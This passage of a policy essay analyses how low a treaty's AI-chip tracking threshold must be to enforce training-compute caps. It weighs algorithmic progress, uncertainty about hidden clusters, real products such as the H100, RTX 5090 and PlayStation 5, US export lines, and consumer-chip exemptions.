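MIRI and the commenter mainly disagree about whether the cap can safely be set at the size of today's largest runs. MIRI agrees that current models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but wants a safety margin below them. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to enter into force. At r = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 today. At r = 20, after two years, the same run would achieve what takes 4 × 10^26 today, which is nearly the size of the runs the commenter used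 as a starting point.

Spread over 50 years, the commenter's tenfold allowance corresponds to an r of about 1.05. At r = 3, it would be used up in 2.1 years. Even this looser limit would therefore last 50 years only if research nearly stopped.

### Revising the rules, adding a margin or slowing research

A treaty could lower its cap on a fixed schedule. This is workable for training runs because a new cap applies to the next run. Choosing the rate would be difficult, since every estimate of r depends on comparing newly released models and the treaty would allow few new ones. The parties would probably have to fix a rate in advance and keep the power to change it quickly after a jump in algorithmic efficiency.

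A schedule works less well for chips that buyers already own. If chips stay usable for L years, inspectors have to start tracking them L years before they matter:

chip rule at time t = threshold(0) / r^(t + L)

With r = 3 and chips that last five years, a treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to track chips from about 3.3 TFLOP/s on its first day, although the cap initially implies a threshold of 790 TFLOP/s. Even a treaty that revises its cap every year therefore needs a margin of r^L in its chip threshold.

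How long any margin lasts depends on r:

years of protection = ln(margin) / ln(r)

The draft treaty's cap is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest known training runs at the start of 2026. If models as capable as the ones those runs produced would still be safe, this margin lasts 15 years at r = 1.5, 5.7 years at r = 3 and 2.7 years at r = 10. A margin needs no further negotiation and covers both sudden and steady progress, up to its size. However, it burdens everyone who owns or sells the additional chips it brings under coverage, from the first day.

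Of these measures, only limits on research lower r itself. Rahman guessed that r would be 1.5 under the draft treaty, which would reduce the margin needed for five years from 243 to 7.6. But no one has tried such limits on AI research, so a verifier can't assume that r would fall to 1.5.

The measures work best together. Research limits keep the margin small enough to be practical, the margin covers chips already sold, and revision deals with developments the parties did not foresee. In the baseline case, five years at r = 1.5 lowers the chip rule to 1.0 TFLOP/s, and also allowing for one 7.2-fold jump lowers it to 0.14 TFLOP/s. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, these figures are 104 and 14 TFLOP/s. If research continued at r = 3, five years without any jump would lower the baseline chip rule to 0.033 TFLOP/s.

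## The combined uncertainty, and what the result means for real chips

The size of the hidden cluster, the length of the run and the utilization are all uncertain. Before writing a threshold into a treaty, a verifier needs to know how far off the threshold could be when all three vary at once, and whether an error that large would change which products the treaty covers.

### An error budget

Every input multiplies or divides the threshold, so they are easiest to compare by the width of their plausible ranges in powers of ten. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

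log(threshold) = log(cap) − log(chips) − log(utilization) − log(time)

Published caps differ by three orders of magnitude, but the parties choose the cap, whereas the other three inputs are estimates. Suppose the verifier's uncertainty about each estimate follows a normal distribution on a base-10 logarithmic scale, centered on the baseline case. A standard deviation of 0.3 puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of two of the central value. Nobody has measured these spreads, so the standard deviations below are judgments that roughly match the evidence in earlier sections.

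| Input | Central value | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | 90% range | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 10,000 | 0.75 | 580 to 170,000 | 81% |
| Run length | 1 year | 0.3 | 4 months to 3 years | 13% |
| Utilization | 40% | 0.2 | 19% to 85% | 6% |

If the three errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the threshold is

√(0.75² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.83

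On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. Here that distance is 1.37 powers of ten, or a factor of about 23 either way. The baseline threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s could therefore be as low as 0.34 or as high as about 190 TFLOP/s.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the size of the hidden cluster. If the verifier knew the exact utilization, the factor would narrow only from 23 to 21. Knowing the exact run length would narrow it to 19, and knowing the exact cluster size would narrow it to 4. A better estimate of how many chips could go missing would therefore improve the threshold much more than further benchmarks of training speed, which would help little.

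The 0.75 for cluster size is also the least reliable number in the budget, because the evidence behind it concerns H100-class chips and the formula needs a count of weak ones. A standard deviation of 1.0 would raise the overall factor from 23 to 56. It is also doubtful that cluster size and run length are independent. Inspectors would probably find a large cluster sooner than a small one, which would shorten its run. A correlation of −0.5 between size and run length would lower the factor to 13. But a government that is good at concealment might run more chips for longer, and a correlation of +0.5 would raise the factor to 38.

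The uncertainty budget excludes algorithmic progress because it affects the threshold through the cap. If the parties lower the cap to keep pace with better methods, the threshold could fall by a factor of 8 to 100,000 over five years, a wider range than the other inputs produce together.

### Why a verifier should choose the low end

With a threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s, there is a 50% chance on this budget that some chip too weak to be covered could still be used to break the cap. Lowering the threshold to 2.2 TFLOP/s reduces that chance to 25%. The chance is 10% at 0.68 TFLOP/s and 5% at 0.34 TFLOP/s.

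As with utilization, setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low, because the parties can raise a low threshold later, but chips already sold without a record are hard to trace. This is a good reason to prefer the low end of the range. How low to go depends on the cost of covering more chips, which the error budget does not estimate.

The verifier should apply this caution only once, because cautious values that each look moderate can combine into a much stricter standard than the verifier may have intended. For example, choosing 100,000 chips, five years and 55% utilization gives a threshold of 0.12 TFLOP/s. Under this uncertainty budget, the true threshold has only about a 1.4% chance of being that low.

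### Where real chips fall

The next table uses the manufacturers' ratings for six products. The last two columns apply the baseline assumptions of a one-year run and 40% utilization.

| Product | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Number needed for 10^24 FLOP | Training by 10,000 of them (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 250 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
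| NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming card (2025) | 210 | 6,704 | 380 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 630 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Intel Xeon 8480+ server processor (2023) | 115 | 1,835 | 690 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Sony PlayStation 5 console (2020) | 21 | 329 | 3,900 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

The RTX 5090's TPP is based on the 419 TFLOP/s it reaches when it adds up results in 16-bit precision, but training usually adds them up in 32-bit precision, which halves the speed. Intel's figure is the product of the processor's 56 cores, 1,024 16-bit operations per core per clock cycle, and two billion cycles per second. Sony rates its console at 10.3 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and its 16-bit speed is double that.

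All six products exceed the baseline threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s. The table below shows what each cap would require the treaty to cover at the central threshold and at the low end of the 90% range.

| Cap (FLOP) | Central threshold (TFLOP/s) | Products covered | Low end (TFLOP/s) | Products added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7.9 | All six | 0.34 | Many recent laptops and phones |
| 10^25 | 79 | All except the console | 3.4 | The console |
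| 10^26 | 790 | H100 | 34 | A100, RTX 5090, V100, Xeon |

The uncertainty matters most for the cap of 10^26 FLOP. At the central threshold, the treaty covers only fast data-center chips, which few companies make or buy. At the low end of the range, it also covers gaming cards and ordinary servers. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the treaty has to cover consumer products at either threshold.

Server processors get less attention than gaming cards, but they may be the harder case. About 350 servers with two Xeons each would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, and many companies own that many. There is little evidence that anyone can train a large model on such processors at 40% utilization, so the number of servers needed is probably higher. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to inspecting data centers partly because more than 80% of data-center electricity goes to work unrelated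 to AI. A threshold that covers server processors would subject much of that unrelated work to inspection.

Using older chips would not hinder a violator much. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the power draw and median rental price of eight-chip servers. A V100 server draws up to 3.5 kW and rents for $3.76 an hour, while an H200 server, whose chips calculate as fast as H100s, draws 10.2 kW and rents for $22.58 an hour. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year takes about 80 V100 servers or ten H200 servers. The V100s would cost a third more to rent and draw 280 kW instead of about 100. Even if they achieved only half the utilization, they would draw far less than the 10 MW at which a data center is reliably recognizable in satellite images.

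### Testing the US export-control line

Some proposals would borrow the definition of an AI chip from US export controls. In the October 2023 version, the main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which is 300 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to data-center chips with high processing speed per square millimeter of silicon. IFP describes the H100 as exceeding the thresholds by almost ten times, which fits the lower threshold, but the H100's TPP is only 3.3 times the higher one.

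The newest US rule on these chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Its summary lists limits on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, license requirements for five more countries, tighter checks on chip factories and the formal end of an earlier rule that was never enforced, but no new performance line. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), still refers to export class 3A090.a, which the 2023 line defines.

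To test the main line against a training cap, take 10,000 chips just below it:

10,000 × 3.0 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The line can therefore support a cap of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP or higher, which includes the 10^26 and 10^27 caps but not 10^24 or 10^25. Even the stricter line at 1,600 allows 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the 10^25 cap.

The combined uncertainty is a factor of 23 in either direction, so chips below the main export line could complete between 1.6 × 10^24 and about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The chance that the line is low enough is about 3% for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 24% for 10^25, 69% for 10^26 and 96% for 10^27. A verifier who wanted 95% confidence could use the line only with the highest published cap.

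Manufacturers have also designed products to fall below the line. NVIDIA made the H20, a slower version of the H100, to comply with the export thresholds, though the United States later required licenses for H20 sales to China anyway. Its 8-bit speed of 296 TFLOP/s gives it a TPP of 2,368. IFP estimates that about 1.46 million H20s were installed by the end of 2025, and under 1% of those could complete about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the baseline year. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 4,750 by NVIDIA's advertised figures, 1% below the line. A treaty threshold would create the same incentive, so it is realistic for the formula to assume a cluster of chips just below the threshold.

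The export line fits low caps poorly, but that isn't a flaw in it as an export rule, since the United States drew it to keep the best chips from rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list chip thresholds for treaties as an open problem. Their examples of borderline hardware are the A100, high-end gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, and server processors with powerful AI units. These are the products that a 10^26 cap covers at the low end of the range but not at the center. Baker and colleagues leave the problem off their list of research priorities because substantial work already exists, including export definitions and models of large training runs. They seem to overrate that work, since the export definitions serve another purpose and the best-known model of training runs estimates how large a run can get rather than how weak a chip can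 be.

### Whether to exempt consumer chips

Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt gaming cards altogether. They acknowledge that the best ones are not much weaker than data-center chips and may even be better value. But large companies don't build data centers from them, for legal and practical reasons, and a buyer who collected a large share of the supply would stand out. Intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would probably notice a state or big company using many of them. Governments also couldn't recall the cards already in people's homes, so restricting new sales would achieve little against a small group determined to misuse them.

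Their exemption would require governments to keep any one buyer from stockpiling the cards, for example by asking distributors to document that a random sample went to ordinary consumers. Governments would also have to make consumer chips less useful in large clusters. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on chips that can run any software or have fast network links. They point to game consoles as a model, because console makers already restrict what software can run.

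Whether this works depends on the cap. At 40% utilization, a one-year run takes about 38,000 RTX 5090s for 10^26 FLOP, 3,800 for 10^25 and 380 for 10^24. A purchase of 38,000 top-end cards would be hard to overlook. But 380 cards are a tiny fraction of the gaming cards sold each year, and at the launch price of $2,000 they would cost about $760,000. The network of mostly consumer cards described earlier achieved 22% utilization, and at that rate the 10^24 run would take about 690 cards.

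Aarne and Petrie have in mind a different kind of agreement, one that governs the most capable models as they improve. They argue that governing this "ever-moving frontier" is enough, without enforcing a fixed limit on capability forever. Matching the largest known training runs at the start of 2026 would take about 190,000 RTX 5090s running for a year, so such an agreement can sensibly exempt the cards. That doesn't mean a fixed cap five hundred times lower could exempt them too.

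Baker and colleagues avoid the same difficulty by confining their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. Anyone who wanted to verify how tens of H100s are used would therefore also have to show that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards, which they consider impractically intrusive.

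Their comparison uses 8-bit integer arithmetic, which makes the gaming cards look relatively stronger. For 16-bit training with results added up in 32-bit precision, 100 RTX 5090s match about 21 H100s, and 100 of the previous generation's best cards match about 17. The correction doesn't change their conclusion. A cluster of 80 H100s could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so enforcing it means verifying at the scale they excluded. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months, near the bottom of their scope, would complete about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

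Scher and colleagues accept the lower cap and rely on their cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents to enforce it. They write that nobody would cross the limit by having a few old game consoles lying around. That is true of households, but a large internet café could cross it, since 38 RTX 5090s exceed the limit when measured by TPP. A PlayStation 5 has 16 GB of memory, so only 81 of them in one building exceed the memory limit of 1,280 GB, while it takes 770 to exceed the limit on speed. Since chips on one site count as a cluster, an ordinary stockroom of consoles could need monitoring unless the treaty's annex excludes consoles from its definition of AI chips.

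The cluster limit also leaves open how inspectors would learn about a new cluster of gaming cards. Scher and Thiergart warn that pooled gaming cards would be a major problem for verification, and that measures against them could seriously harm privacy. They note that cryptocurrency miners have already pooled computing resources. They expect whistleblowers or state intelligence to detect any large effort to pool cards. That is plausible for tens of thousands of cards, but much less so for 380.

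Recording only large sales could be a compromise. If the draft treaty's "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent refers to the size of the sale, sellers would have to record orders of at least three RTX 5090s or 49 consoles. Most people who buy a gaming computer would not appear in the records, so this would be far less intrusive than tracking every card. It would miss many small purchases, but it would give inspectors some initial leads. It would also fit Aarne and Petrie's condition that governments prevent stockpiling.

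Negotiators may still decide that consumer hardware is too hard to verify and leave it out. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 didn't cover underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite in support of phasing in the cluster limit. An AI treaty could make a similar exception, but the parties would then have to admit that its cap is higher in practice than on paper.

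### Whether low thresholds help while fast chips are missing

A more basic objection to a low threshold is that a violator with about 80 untraced H100s doesn't need weak chips to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Tracking every games console looks pointless while on the order of a million faster chips might be unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate.

The table shows how much training one violator could do in the baseline year if it combined some untraced H100s with 10,000 chips just below the coverage threshold in the same run.

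| Untraced H100s in the cluster | Threshold 300 TFLOP/s | Threshold 79 TFLOP/s | Threshold 7.9 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 80 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

With no untraced H100s, lowering the threshold from the export line to 7.9 TFLOP/s reduces the possible training by a factor of 38. With 10,000 untraced H100s, the reduction is less than a quarter, and with 100,000 it is about 3%.

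This suggests a rule of thumb. Ten thousand chips at the threshold equal the untraced H100s in total speed when

threshold (TFLOP/s) ≈ untraced H100s / 10

Lowering the threshold below that point can at most halve what the violator can do. If one violator could have 1,000 missing H100s, a threshold of about 100 TFLOP/s gets most of the benefit. If it could have 10,000, there is little point in tracking anything slower than an H100. The formula's 7.9 TFLOP/s is worth enforcing only if the number of missing H100s is about 80 or fewer.

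The untraced chips probably have many different owners, but even 0.1% of a million chips is 1,000, so the objection is strong for any treaty that takes effect with records like today's.

Defenders of a low threshold can reply that the records will improve. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, using manufacturers' sales records and government registries. They expect it to count most chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority and export rules already require them to keep records. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors need to find hidden capacity only once, when the treaty begins. The number of untraced chips then shrinks as they fail or are found, whereas chips below the coverage threshold remain on sale every year.

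If a hidden group of 10,000 H100s lost half of its remaining chips to failure or discovery every three years, it would take about 21 years to shrink to 80. Waiting for old chips to disappear is therefore not enough, and the reply depends on the census. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could hardly reach perfect coverage or prove that no government has a secret data center, since a government could pressure companies to falsify their records. They hope only to reduce the missing capacity to a level comparable with marginal sources such as consumer chips. That would be good enough for an agreement about frontier models, but it would leave far more than 80 H100s unaccounted for.

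The reply is more convincing about records than about inspections. Because a registry costs little to run, Aarne and Petrie would set the registration threshold for data-center chips comparatively low, so that closer oversight remains possible if weaker chips turn out to be dangerous. A treaty could register V100-class chips from the start but not inspect them until faster chips were counted accurately enough for those inspections to matter.

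The objection also applies less to private groups than to governments. A government may be able to divert thousands of H100s, and a low threshold would hardly slow it down. A private group is unlikely to have access to those chips, but it could buy a few hundred gaming cards on the open market for less than a million dollars. Recording large sales of weaker chips would help against such a group even if the count of H100s never improved.
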